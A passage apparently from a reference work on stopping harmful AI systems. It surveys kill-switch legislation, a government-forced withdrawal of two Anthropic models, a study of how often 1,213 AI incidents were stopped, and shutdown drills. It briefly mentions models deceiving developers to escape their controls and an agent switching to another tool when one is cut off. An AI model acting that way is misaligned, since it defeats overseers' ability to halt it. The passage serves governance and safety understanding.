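- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would make large developers keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use or shut the system down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it.
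- California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to state in advance when they would do so. They also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.
- California's PAUSE Act would have applied to companion chatbots. If a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot had to stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote.

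The Kill Switch Act moves part of the decision from the company to the government, which could help when commercial pressure makes a company reluctant to stop a system. But it would also add a person who knows less about the system and needs time to learn what is happening. S.B. 1047 was closer to the previous example because it made developers weigh the harm of a stop and choose the conditions for one before an emergency. Of the three, only the PAUSE Act is built around a temporary interruption, and it relied on an automatic trigger so nobody had to decide to start it.

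The state laws that have passed require less. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model.

The US government has nevertheless forced a stop. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored the last of the access on 1 July. The company objected that the government had shown no harm. The episode suggests that a legal order can quickly overcome a company's reluctance, but that a blunt control may stop much more than intended.

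### Whether AI incidents had a usable stop

Perez also examined how often anyone had stopped an AI system that was causing harm. He had AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI independently classify 1,400 reported incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. He excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%). Institutions stopped it in most of the other 241. Companies withdrew systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered stops in 58, courts ordered them in 41, and platforms or other infrastructure providers cut systems off in 34. Technical controls inside the system stopped it in the remaining 32.

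In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that one was available but unused. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he attributed its absence to a lack of legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and a lack of technology in 126. But for AI agents and other highly autonomous systems, technology was what was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

Many of the 340 unused stops probably differ from the failures of intervention described throughout this reference, because Perez counts a stop as available if anyone could have pressed a switch or used a legal power. Under this definition, a regulator that never opened a case counts the same as an operator who hesitated at a control panel. The study has no data on what anyone feared or trusted, so it cannot show how many of the 340 involved a frightened or overtrusting person.

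The 80% figure is also hard to interpret. A system that did all its damage in an instant counts as not stopped, even if its owner withdrew it the next day. Perez acknowledges that the database is less likely to include stops that quietly prevented harm. Many of the incidents involve deepfakes and other false content, where "stopping the system" means something different from shutting down a machine.

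The two AI models that classified the incidents agreed on what had stopped a system about 80% of the time, but on whether a stop had been feasible only about 60% of the time. Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five. The finding that institutions stop AI systems more often than built-in switches do is fairly secure, because the gap is large. The division between unused and missing stops is much less secure, because it depends on whether a stop was feasible, and the models agreed on that less often.

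### Practising a shutdown

A system can have a stop control that fails when someone needs it. Perez lists six places where a person could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies may control them. If one tool is cut off, the agent may try another, and shutting down the model does not recall messages it has already sent. Cutting the power may destroy records that investigators need.

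A drill can reveal such problems before an emergency. Microsoft's internal AI standard, which Perez cites, already requires developers to document how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every user. A drill would replace the written estimate with a measured time. It could also show whether the people on duty know who may order a shutdown and whether they can confirm that the system has stopped. On the Deepwater Horizon, Pleasant apparently took a panel light as confirmation.

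No controlled study has yet compared AI teams that practise shutdowns with teams that do not, so the best guide is studies of pilots. These suggest varying the fault and not announcing the exercise, unlike the rig's fire drills, which took place at 10:30 every Sunday. An unannounced shutdown of a live hospital or power system could hurt people, so operators of such systems would need a realistic copy to practise on. Repeating the exercise some months later with a different fault would also show how long the effects of training last, which the studies of pilots left unresolved.
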